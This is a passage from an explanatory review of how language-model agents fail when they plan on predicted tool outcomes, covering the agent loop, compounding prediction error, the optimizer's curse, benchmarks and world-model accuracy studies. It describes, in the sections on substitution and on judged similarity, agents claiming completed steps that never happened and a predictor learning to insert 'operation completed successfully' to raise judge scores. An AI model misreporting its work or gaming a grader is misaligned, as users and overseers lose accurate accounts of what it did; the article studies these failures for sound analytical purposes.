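# How language-model agents fail when they plan on their own predictions of tool outcomes

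## What it means to act on a predicted outcome

A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools. The model writes a call to a browser, a terminal or a programming interface (API), software carries out the call and returns the result as text or an image, and the model writes its next call. The software around the model is called the harness, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

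A predicted outcome is the model's prediction of what an action will return or change, made before or instead of observing the result. An agent sometimes plans its next step on a predicted outcome when it could wait for the real one. At other times it has no choice, because it must decide whether to delete a file or submit an order before it can see what happens. The questions are how often these predictions are wrong and when a wrong one damages the task.

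### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to move three spreadsheets, `january.csv`, `february.csv` and `march.csv`, into a folder called `archive`. The agent first issues `ls *.csv` to list the files ending in ".csv", and the harness runs the command and returns three names. The text the environment actually returns after an action is called the observation. The agent reads it, then issues `mkdir archive` to create the folder. This command returns an error because a regular file called `archive` already exists in that directory, so the agent picks another folder name or asks the user.

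The state of the environment is everything that is true of the computer at that moment, including the old file. The listing showed the agent only part of that state. This limit is called partial observability, and agents on real computers normally face it.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines the environment as $\langle S, A, O, T \rangle$, where $S$, $A$ and $O$ are the possible states, actions and observations, and the transition function $T: S \times A \to S$ gives the next state for each state and action. The agent chooses its action $a_t$ based on the instruction, the current observation, and its earlier actions and observations. It does not see the state $s_t$ itself. On WebArena's websites, $T$ is deterministic because the site's code fixes what each click does. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lets $T$ return probabilities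 instead. For example, a command to turn off the lights might work nine times in ten and otherwise leave them on because of a network delay. The paper also gives the agent a belief state, which is its running estimate of the state it cannot see.

A world model, written $\hat{T}$, is anything that stands in for $T$ by predicting the next state from the current state and an action. The agent's own language model can serve as one, or developers can train a separate one. Either way, the agent can only give it an estimate of the current state, so the prediction is $\hat{T}(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$, where both the model $\hat{T}$ and the estimate $\hat{s}_t$ may be wrong.

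A precondition is a fact that must hold for an action to take effect. For `mkdir archive`, the name `archive` must be free. Executability is whether an action can take effect in the current state. In this example, the name is already taken, so the command is not executable.

### Three ways a prediction enters a plan

Go back to the moment when the agent has seen the three file names and nothing else.

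In explicit lookahead, the agent writes out the imagined results of several candidate actions and chooses among the actions by those results. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, use this rule for their web agent, WebDreamer:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathrm{score}(\mathrm{sim}(o_t, a))$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ predicts what follows from action $a$ given the observation $o_t$, and $\mathrm{score}$ rates how much the predicted result helps the task. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that $\mathrm{sim}$ predicts. When the same model generates and scores the predictions, the lookahead is called self-simulation.

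For the file task, one candidate might be `mkdir archive`, with the imagined result "an empty folder appears". Another might be `mv january.csv archive`, with the imagined result "the first file is in the folder". An agent that ranks by progress will prefer the move. But `archive` is an ordinary file, so `mv` normally replaces it with the January spreadsheet without warning, and the old file is lost. The command prints nothing, just as it would if the prediction were right. If the agent had chosen `mkdir`, the same false assumption would only have produced an error message.

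An unchecked assumption involves no written prediction. The agent issues several dependent commands as if each will succeed:

`mkdir archive; mv january.csv archive; mv february.csv archive; mv march.csv archive`

Because semicolons separate the commands, the shell runs each one even if the one before it failed. `mkdir` fails, and each move then overwrites the result of the last, leaving a single file called `archive` that contains the March figures. The agent receives the error message from `mkdir` only after all four commands have run. Joining the commands with `&&` would have stopped the sequence at the failure. This protection is limited, because `&&` only tests whether a command reported an error. An agent that assumed the folder existed and left out `mkdir` would see three successful moves and lose the same data. Some of the incidents in deployed systems follow this general pattern.

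In substitution, the agent treats an expected result as one it received. For example, it might send `mkdir archive` alone and, after the connection times out, write "the folder now exists" and carry on with the moves. It might also run the moves and tell the user that all three files are in the folder, although no listing has shown them there. Lin and colleagues classify this as execution hallucination, in which an agent claims to have completed a stage that never took place.

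Substitution can usually be told apart from an unchecked assumption by reading the record of the run. An agent making an unchecked assumption sends the later commands before any result could have come back, whereas in substitution the agent could have checked the result but supplied it itself. An agent can also combine routes, for example by choosing a four-step plan by lookahead and then sending all four steps as one batch.

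### What the prediction can be wrong about

The term "hallucination" is too broad to be useful here. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) narrows it to claims that are false of a stated reference world and separates it from planning errors, where the agent has its facts right but chooses badly. In the paper's web example, an agent tries to click a "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons are labelled "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent may know what clicking does, but it is wrong about which buttons the page has, which is an error in $\hat{s}$.

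A wrong belief about what an action does is an error in $\hat{T}$. Suppose the agent has seen the old file called `archive` and expects `mv` to refuse to overwrite it. The prediction is wrong even though the agent knows what the directory contains. Liu and colleagues' definition covers both this kind of error and wrong beliefs about the state, since their reference world can include transition rules as well as states. Planning requires distinguishing the two because they are corrected differently. Checking the directory again corrects a wrong belief about its contents, but correcting a wrong belief about `mv` takes documentation or a trial run. Lin and colleagues trace many errors about tools to incomplete or inaccurate documentation, and to tools that changed after the model's training.

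Calling a tool that does not exist is a different mistake. If the agent calls `move_files` and the harness offers no such tool, the action is outside $A$. The harness will ordinarily reject the call and the files will stay where they are, so the mistake does little harm unless the agent continues as though the call had worked.

One remedy is execution feedback, which is information from actually running an action, a program or a test, such as the error from `mkdir`. Another is a verification step, a separate check that an action can work (is `archive` a folder?) or that it had the intended effect (are the files in it?). A third is a reflection loop, in which the model criticises its own attempt and tries again, with or without new observations. Researchers study these remedies through trajectories, the recorded sequences of actions and observations on a task. Some experiments add an oracle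 condition, in which the agent sees the true outcome of each candidate action before it chooses.

### ReAct and RAP

Two early designs differed on whether a model should receive real observations while it reasons. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between written thoughts, actions and real observations. One of their examples shows why they included the thoughts. In a simulated household, an agent prompted only to act kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one.

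The question-answering experiments in ReAct show why the team wanted the model to observe tool results. One version of the model could search Wikipedia between thoughts, while another reasoned from memory alone, a method known as chain of thought. The team labelled 200 trajectories by hand, half from each method and split evenly between right and wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of the failures with search. But reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated itself, made up 47% of the failures with search, compared with 16% from memory. Another 23% of the failures with search followed searches that returned nothing useful. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with search, at 27.4% compared with 29.4%. Combining the two methods gave the best results.

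*ReAct*'s larger gains were on interactive tasks, but the cause of those gains is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on household tasks to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task, not to the interleaving of thought and action. This weakens the case for ReAct as a planning method but does not affect the hand count of invented facts, which concerned question answering.

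The ReAct format also makes substitution easy to understand, because thoughts and observations both join the context, the running text from which the model picks its next action. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but once the thought "the folder now exists" is in the context, later steps can build on it much as they would on terminal output.

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which uses one language model in two roles. Under one prompt the model proposes actions, and under another it predicts the state that follows each action. Monte Carlo tree search then explores the branches. It extends a promising path, simulates further steps to an end point, and uses the rewards to update its estimate of the value of each action along the path. RAP does all of this "without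 interacting with the external real environment".

On Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks into a given arrangement, RAP with LLaMA-33B, a small model even then, solved 64% of problems that needed two, four or six steps. Chain of thought with the same model failed almost completely. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) gives RAP's reward as a weighted product $r_1^{\alpha} r_2^{1-\alpha}$, where $r_1$ reflects how likely the model considers the action and $r_2$ reflects how far the new state meets the goal. The new state is itself a prediction, so an error in it directly affects the score.

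The result is good evidence that imagined outcomes can help, but the setting suits them unusually well. The problem text describes every block, the rules never change, and the experimenters used those rules to generate the list of valid moves, so the model did not have to work out on its own which moves were possible. An agent working in a terminal has none of these advantages when the directory contains a file it has not seen listed.

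### Why anyone plans on predictions

Instead of predicting outcomes, an agent could try actions and observe the results. Gu and colleagues give the main objection, which is that many actions on real websites, such as submitting an order or creating an account, cannot be undone. A search agent that tries its options has to return to an earlier state after a bad one. In a test environment, it can reset the site and replay its actions up to that point, but it cannot reset a live site such as Amazon.

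Simulating actions can also be faster than trying them. On one benchmark's shopping site, Gu and colleagues found that an agent that searched by trying real actions took 786 seconds and 11.4 actions per task, while their simulating agent took 179 seconds and 4.5 actions. A plain agent that took one step after another also needed 4.5 actions but finished in 88 seconds, about half the simulating agent's time. Acting on unchecked assumptions reduces the number of model calls, since each observation the agent waits for requires another call. An agent can issue four commands with one call if it batches them, but needs four calls to issue them separately. Substitution has no similar practical rationale.

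If a snapshot can restore the environment, the argument from irreversibility mostly no longer applies, and only the argument from cost remains. It is therefore useful to know which test environments allow a reset.

### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks supply much of the evidence on these questions.

- WebArena, from Zhou and colleagues, has 812 tasks on self-hosted working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, and it judges success by the answer given or the state that results.
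- VisualWebArena, which Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *VisualWebArena*, built on the same framework, has 910 tasks on classifieds, shopping and forum sites that require the agent to interpret images.
- Online-Mind2Web, from Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, with an automatic judge that agrees with human graders about 85% of the time.
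- OSWorld, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, has 369 tasks in real desktop software, each with its own checking script, inside virtual machines that keep any damage away from the host computer.
- ALFWorld, from Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, has six types of household task in text form, in which the agent reads only about its last action and its present location, and a failed action returns the words "Nothing happens" with no reason.
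- SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes, has 500 human-checked software issues from the 2,294 in *SWE-bench* (2023), and an agent's fix must pass tests that the agent cannot see.

These web benchmarks each have weaknesses that affect predictions. WebArena and VisualWebArena keep their state from one task to the next (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026, *WebArena-Pro*), so an agent can encounter changes that it made during an earlier task and has no record of. Live sites change between runs and sometimes block agents. *Back to Basics* (2026) dropped 20 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks because nine sites blocked its network, so its scores are not comparable with those on the full set.

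SWE-bench Verified has become outdated fastest. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of it in August 2024, and by February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Every frontier model in the company's contamination check could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some problems. A model that can reproduce a fix from training has less need to run anything, which complicates comparisons on this benchmark between agents with and without execution feedback.

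## Theory: how prediction errors become wrong choices

An agent whose predictions are right nine times in ten may succeed or fail at its task, depending on how many predictions it chains together before it sees a real outcome, how many options it compares, and whether its errors concern facts that determine the right choice.

### Errors compound over steps

If each predicted step is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that ten consecutive steps are all correct is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. With 0.99 per step, it is about 0.90. An agent that reads a real observation after every step still mispredicts one step in ten at the 0.9 rate, but it bases each new prediction on what happened, so an error in one prediction does not carry over into the next.

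The figure of 0.35 depends heavily on the assumption that prediction errors are independent. In the file task, all three moves rest on the belief that `archive` is a folder, so either all of them go as predicted or none do. If ten steps rested in this way on one belief with a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all ten went as predicted would also be 0.9. Average accuracy can also hide a step that is hard to predict. If accuracy is 0.99 on nine steps and 0.09 on the tenth, the average is 0.9, but the chance that all ten predictions are right is only 0.08.

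Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured how prediction errors compound in an "event world", a system that other actors also change. They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and all the orders take effect at once. Language models predicted five boards in a row, working either from the true previous board each time or from their own last prediction. A rules engine supplied the true boards. With every player's orders in the prompt, GPT-6-Sol scored 96.4 out of 100 for placing units on the fifth board when it worked from true boards, and 83.4 when it worked from its own predictions. With only one player's orders, the scores were 86.6 and 53.9.

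Few predicted boards were entirely correct after five steps. When given the true fourth board, GPT-6-Sol predicted the fifth exactly in 57% of 500 chains. If five independent steps each had that success rate, 6% of chains would end on the right board, but only 0.2% did when the model worked from its own predictions. One reason is that some steps were harder than others. Every chain began with a movement phase, in which units move and fight, and in a one-step test the model got 10% of boards right in those phases and 71% in the others. Another reason is that a chain ended if the software could not read a prediction.

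Reinforcement learning has a standard result on compounding, the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. Take one fixed way of acting and work out its expected total reward twice, once in the real environment and once in an imperfect model of it. The lemma limits how far apart the two totals can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, the model has the rewards right, and at every step it puts at most a share $\delta$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the totals differ by at most

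$$\delta \, \frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

The limit grows with the square of the horizon because an early error can spoil every later reward. With $\delta = 0.1$, it is 4.5 points out of 10 over ten steps and 19 out of 20 over twenty. Lobel and Parr showed that this limit is looser than necessary, since it keeps adding new error after the prediction has already gone wrong. Their limit is the tightest possible, at 3.5 points over ten steps and 11.2 over twenty. An agent that picks the plan the model rates highest can fall short of the best plan by up to twice the limit, because the model may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one.

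Most agent benchmarks score only the final state, and under that scoring the error grows more slowly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026), which studies agents that write machine-learning programs, shows that the error in a predicted final score is at most $H\delta$ plus the error of the evaluator that scores the predicted end state.

All these limits require a $\delta$ that holds in every state the plan could reach. Nobody can measure that for a language model on the open web, so the lemma is more useful as a warning about long horizons than as a forecast. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites the quadratic growth as the reason some methods keep imagined sequences under about ten steps. WebDreamer tests the same concern on websites by varying the horizon.

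### Choosing the best-looking option favours overrated ones

Suppose an agent predicts the chance of success for several equally good actions, and its predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each prediction is right on average, but the agent picks the action with the highest prediction, which is probably too high. With 4 candidates, the highest prediction is about 0.21 too high on average, and with 10 it is about 0.31 too high. If every action has a 0.5 chance of success, an agent with 10 candidates will on average predict a chance of about 0.81 for the one it picks.

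*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. The two figures above (1.03 and 1.54 standard deviations) follow from its table, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints along with a short proof. The winner's prediction is at least as high as the prediction for the truly best option. Its true value is no higher than that option's true value. The winner's error is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best option, which averages zero.

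The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures for three options, the chosen option's estimate is 0.85 standard deviations too high if the true values are equal. If they are two standard deviations apart, the estimate is only 0.21 standard deviations too high, and the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

The excess also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated, because an error that raises every prediction equally gives no option an advantage. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, so at $r = 0.5$ the winning prediction out of 10 is 0.22 too high. In self-simulation, one model writes all the predictions, so their errors are likely to be somewhat correlated.

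The candidate with the highest estimate can still be the best one available, even if that estimate is too high. The overestimate does harm when the agent compares that candidate with an option that wasn't among the candidates, such as stopping or asking the user. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that accepting only estimates above a threshold also leads to overestimation, even with one candidate. Suppose a change would lower a score by 0.2, and the estimate of its effect has a normal error with standard deviation 0.2. If the agent adopts the change only when the estimate is positive, the estimates it acts on are on average about 0.31 too high.

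Ni and colleagues' study tested selection with an agent that played Diplomacy against six copies of DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players. At each movement phase, the agent drew up to ten candidate sets of orders and a language model predicted the board after each. The agent then played the set with the most predicted supply centres (the territories that players compete for), with a small credit for surviving units. When the model's input included the opponents' orders, more candidates brought more centres, and with ten candidates a small model fine-tuned on 320,000 transitions did nearly as well as the rules engine. When the input included only the agent's own orders, the agent gained almost nothing. In a run with up to 32 candidates, the predicted gain of the chosen orders kept rising, but the realised gain did not.

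The predicted gain rose with the number of candidates, but the realised gain stayed flat. The curse produces this pattern when predictions carry almost no information about which option is better. The candidates did differ in quality, since the agent found better ones when the model had all the orders. The rise in predicted gain would be weak evidence of the curse on its own, because the best of many options usually is better than the best of a few.

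The study also found that predictions were optimistic even without a choice among candidates. DipNet played 500 games for ten phases inside a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which simulated the opponents, and kept at least its starting number of centres in 82.8% of them. It did so in 42.2% when its orders were replayed in the real engine, and in 65.0% when it played in the engine from the start. The simulated opponents were probably weaker than DipNet. But part of the drop occurred because the replayed orders were fixed in advance, so the agent could not react to what happened. Even plans made with the opponents' orders in view succeeded in only 50.6% of replays. A terminal with a single user has no opponents, so these figures apply best to systems where other people edit the same files or buy the same stock.

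Generating more candidates is a poor substitute for better predictions. In an idealised calculation with normally distributed values, Lee and colleagues find that a judge that picks the better of two options 61.5% of the time needs 907 candidates to match a judge that is right 79.4% of the time when choosing from only 8.

### Only some errors change the choice

An agent still chooses correctly if the best option is better than the runner-up by more than twice the largest prediction error. For example, if two actions have true success chances of 0.8 and 0.5 and each prediction is off by at most 0.1, the agent at worst predicts 0.7 and 0.6, and it still picks the better action.

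In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) separated the size of a prediction error from the part of the state it affects. Their test agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task, such as the agent's position and whether it carries the key, and six are distractors, such as a colour. The researchers added noise to chosen numbers in otherwise perfect predictions. Two models with total errors within 1% of each other succeeded in 97% and 37% of episodes, and the more successful one had noise only in the distractors. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers, which the paper calls decision-relevant prediction error.

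Errors on relevant numbers did harm only when they were large enough to put the agent or the key in the wrong cell, and they did more harm the further ahead the planner looked. Which numbers were relevant also depended on the task. When the task was changed so that the colour decided which of two goals was safe, the success rate of a model with noise on the colour fell from 97% to 82%.

These were not language models, and the design guaranteed part of the result because the planner read only the six relevant numbers. A language model that scores a predicted web page reads all of it, so an invented banner might sway the score. The measure also predicted success poorly for the seven models that learned from data. The one with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded in 4% of episodes. Another was trained on random moves, which included so few key pickups that it never learned what a pickup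 does. Its average errors were small, but it never reached the goal. This may be the paper's most relevant finding for agents that act on files and accounts, because destructive commands are also rare and a low average error can hide a failure to predict their effects.

Errors common to all the options tend to matter less than errors that differ between them, but the evidence is mixed. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of model that predict compressed representations of images on four simulated control tasks. The part of the error common to all actions made up most of it in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those, correcting only the part that differed between actions improved the choice of actions more than correcting the common part did. The other combinations gave no clear answer on at least one measure,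 and in a separate experiment with a fifth model, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks.

A prediction can also be irrelevant because the agent would have chosen the same action without it. A placebo study on ALFWorld tests this by replacing predictions with filler.

### When a check pays

Looking further ahead cannot replace checking, because only an observation adds new evidence. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent choosing by predicted outcomes can never do better than the best possible choice from the information it already had, however long it reasons. Real models fall short of that limit, so imagining outcomes can still help them, as it did in RAP.

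Let $p$ be the chance that a prediction is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check catches the error, $L$ the loss that catching it avoids, and $c$ the cost of the check. Without a check the expected loss is $pL$. With one it is $c + p(1-d)L$. The check pays when the second is smaller, which simplifies to

$$p \, d \, L > c$$

If the check sometimes raises a false alarm, the expected cost of those alarms belongs on the right-hand side too.

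In the file task, suppose the agent's belief about whether `archive` exists is wrong 10% of the time, and a directory listing takes 5 seconds and catches the mistake 95% of the time. If the next command is `mkdir archive`, a wrong belief wastes one failed call, which also takes about 5 seconds. Checking first saves $0.1 \times 0.95 \times 5 \approx 0.5$ seconds on average but takes 5, so the agent should run the command without checking and read the error if it fails.

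If the next command is `mv january.csv archive`, the old file disappears. If recreating it takes an hour, the check saves $0.1 \times 0.95 \times 3600 = 342$ seconds on average and still takes only 5. Skipping the check would make sense only if the belief were wrong less than about once in 700 times. If a snapshot could restore the file in a minute, the average saving would fall to 5.7 seconds, barely more than the check takes. Shared errors make the check more worthwhile here, because one listing covers all three moves.

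$p$ is the hardest term to estimate. The agent needs the error rate for the actions it picks, and because of the optimizer's curse, harmful errors are more common among those actions than among actions in general. Models also tend to overrate themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts for tasks, and they still predicted success more than half the time after failing half the tasks. Their decisions were consistent with their estimates, but those estimates were too high. An agent with that bias will underestimate $p$ and check too rarely.

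Training on real results can improve the estimate. Lee and colleagues started with a model that picked the better of two programs 54.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 89%. After they trained it on 5,000 pairs of executed programs, its confidence was at least 90% on 38% of pairs, and it chose correctly on 95.2% of those. An agent with such a selector could run the programs only when the selector's confidence is low.

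The rule also assumes that the check misses errors only by chance. A directory listing nearly meets this assumption because its result does not depend on what the agent believes. A model that rereads its own plan may repeat the false belief that produced the plan, which makes $d$ low exactly when the prediction is wrong. If $d$ falls from 0.95 to 0.2 in the `mv` case, the check still saves more time on average than it takes, but the remaining expected loss rises from 18 seconds to 288.

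## Direct tests: can models predict what an action will do?

Whether a prediction is worth checking depends on $p$, the chance that it is wrong. Researchers estimate $p$ by giving a model a state and an action, asking it to predict the result, and comparing its prediction with what the environment returns. The measured error rates range from almost zero to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what each test counts as correct and how much of the state the model can see.

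### What counts as a right answer

In the earlier example, the real output of `mkdir archive` in a directory where an ordinary file already has that name is an error message ending in "File exists".

Exact-match scoring counts a prediction as correct only if its text, or its record of the state, is identical to the real one. This prevents lenient grading, but it marks "error: archive is already there" as wrong when the real message is worded differently, even though an agent could safely plan on that prediction. It also rewards copying, because a model that repeats the previous state is correct whenever an action changes nothing. A high average can therefore hide poor predictions of the actions that do change something.

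In a multiple-choice test, the model might choose between an empty output and the error message "File exists". Random guessing scores 50%, and the model's score depends on how plausible the wrong options are. The options can also give away the answer, since reading "File exists" can lead the model to consider that a file might be in the way. An agent has no list of options during a task, so it would have to think of that possibility itself. The next-page test behind the web agent WMA uses this format, with two candidate pages.

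Judged similarity uses a second model to score the prediction against the real output. The judge can accept a paraphrase, but it may also reward layout and style in a prediction that gets the one important fact wrong. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same predictions. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient in every domain and GPT-5.2 the strictest, though all three ranked the models in nearly the same order. When the team used a judge's scores as a training reward, the model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, which raised its scores without making it more accurate.

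Predictions of numerical outcomes can be scored in finer detail. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), for example, compares the size and direction of predicted and actual changes.

### Text games and a simulated shop

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports an early direct test of GPT-4, using 2,954 transitions from 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. GPT-4 received the complete state as structured data, the action and, in most conditions, the game's rules, and had to write the next state.

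The team separated an action's direct effects from the changes the environment then makes. For example, turning on a tap sets the tap to "on", and the water then fills a cup in the sink. Where something changed, GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of the direct effects and 49.7% of the environment's changes correctly. When it had to predict both at once, its best score was 59.9% where something changed and 73.9% where nothing did. Many errors involved properties that require arithmetic or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. In the combined task, GPT-4 also tended to leave some values unchanged even though it could update them correctly when asked only about the environment's changes.

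Four of the researchers tried the task themselves on the five games where GPT-4 was worst at predicting direct effects. They scored 80%, while GPT-4 scored 49% on a sample chosen so that it would get about half right.

Training on such transitions helps models more when the state stays the same than when it changes. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used the same test set and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct predictions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, this raised accuracy by 34.7 points where the state stayed the same and by 8.9 points where it changed. The model then came close to GPT-4 overall but remained behind it on changed states.

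In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained much higher scores by fine-tuning on tens of thousands of recorded runs. They tested predictions in five environments. To count as correct, a prediction had to match the actual result exactly and indicate correctly whether the task was complete. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for a strong general model and for a small model they trained.

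| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (simulated online shop) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (API calls) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The near-perfect results in ALFWorld and SciWorld need some qualification because the predictor received a full description of the starting state, including things an agent would have to discover, such as what is inside a closed drawer. It had no such description in the other three environments, where many errors remained after training.

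Exact match also makes the untrained models look weaker than they are. TextWorld can describe one state in several ways, so the team treats exact-match scores there as a lower bound. On SciWorld, GPT-5 got only 13.1% without examples, worse than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, but 49.4% with three. Most of that jump probably came from seeing how the environment words its replies, since three examples can't teach a model much science.

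Li and colleagues then let seven agents play whole episodes inside the fine-tuned Qwen predictor and replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided each agent's success rate on replay by its success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start. The average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but 0.67 in WebShop. So errors do not have to compound badly over an episode if the rules are fixed and the predictor knows the starting state. A high ratio does not mean that the agent succeeds often. GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 1 in ALFWorld because it succeeded in 7.7% of tasks both on replay and when it worked in the real environment from the start.

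### Terminals, phones and search engines

Predictions about real software are harder to score, because much of what the software returns depends on files and web pages the model has never seen. Zuo and colleagues built a test from 2,170 steps that strong agents had taken in real environments. Given the earlier steps and the next action, the model predicts what the environment will return. A judge marks the prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness. The marks are averaged into a score out of 100, which is not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

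The team trained two models on more than 10 million recorded runs to predict observations. The table shows the smaller model's results before and after this training, with GPT-5.4 for comparison. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way for agents to call outside tools.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-35B, before | Qwen-AgentWorld-35B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | 70.1 | 57.9 | 64.8 |
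| Web search | 37.3 | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| Terminal | 53.7 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Software engineering | 66.3 | 47.6 | 65.6 |
| Android | 60.0 | 53.2 | 58.2 |
| Web pages | 51.8 | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| Desktop | 68.6 | 56.3 | 65.9 |
| Average | 58.3 | 47.7 | 56.4 |

Training brought the small model close to GPT-5.4, improving it most in software engineering and least on web pages. The larger trained model averaged 58.7. Search stayed the hardest domain for every model. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five dimensions throughout reinforcement learning.

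Under the marking rules for terminals, a prediction can score well and still mislead an agent that plans on it. The judge requires an exact match for anything the earlier steps determine, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written. For files that existed beforehand, the prediction only has to be plausible. This is fair to a simulator, which has no information about what is on a particular disk. But an agent that has not yet listed its directory might predict a listing with no `archive` in it. That prediction would be plausible and could score well, but an agent that planned on it would overwrite the old file.

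The same team wrote automatic checks for steps with a definite answer. In the terminal, GPT-5.4 passed 88.7% of the checks on whether an invalid command returns a suitable error, but only 53.7% of those on whether the output agrees with changes made many steps earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.0% and 56.1%, respectively.

### Newer models and side effects

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including several released since the summer, on 1,632 items covering code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each item gives the model a history and a final action and asks it to predict the result. The researchers ran each action to obtain the true result. An automatic comparison scores the clear cases and a judge scores the rest. A prediction with a wrong value fails, even if the rest reads well.

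GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.6%, far ahead of Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. There were 631 items that no model solved. The researchers counted refusals as failures, which penalized the Claude models because their safeguards blocked many items. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.4% overall but refused 675 items, so it passed about 45% of those it answered. The refused items may have been harder or easier than the others.

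The results here show the same pattern as the text games. On average, the models succeeded on 43.5% of items where the action changed nothing and 5.1% of items where it had a side effect the action did not name, as when deleting a folder also deletes the files in it. The second figure reflects the difficulty of long histories as well as side effects, because 945 of the 977 items in that group come from long artificial histories. GPT-6 Astra's lead came mostly from such items. It passed 33.5% of those that combined a side effect with a deciding event more than 40 turns earlier, while the median for the other models was 2.2%.

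Among the answered failures, 53% contained at least one wrong value. The rest left out or added fields, or had no fields to compare. When the real action worked, the models predicted an error in only 1.2% of cases.

### What a program will print

Programs offer a cleaner test because the source code and input can fully determine the answer. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can predict what each of 800 Python functions, 3 to 13 lines long, will return. GPT-4 got 81% right when it reasoned step by step.

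In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the Code World Model, for this kind of prediction. It learned from records of running Python code, which list the value of each variable after each line, and from agents' actions and observations in software containers. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) found that the model scored 85.0% on CRUXEval's output questions.

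Short functions are now too easy for the best models. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tests models on 371 longer programs, mostly solutions to programming contest problems, each with a small and a large input. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of cases with the small input and 77.0% with the large one. The larger inputs also change which parts of the code run, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone. The model scored 65.5% when asked for the values of certain variables partway through a loop.

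Reasoning before answering had a far greater effect. With reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 74.8% to 25.2% across all questions, and its score on the variables inside the loop fell to 7.8%. An agent that issues several commands without thinking about their results probably performs closer to the lower figures.

Larger codebases remain difficult even when the model can read every file. In *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026), models could open any file in a repository but could not run the code. The best score was 53% on questions about the path a test takes through a single function. Models solved almost none of the questions about how data moves through the program.

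### Will this test pass?

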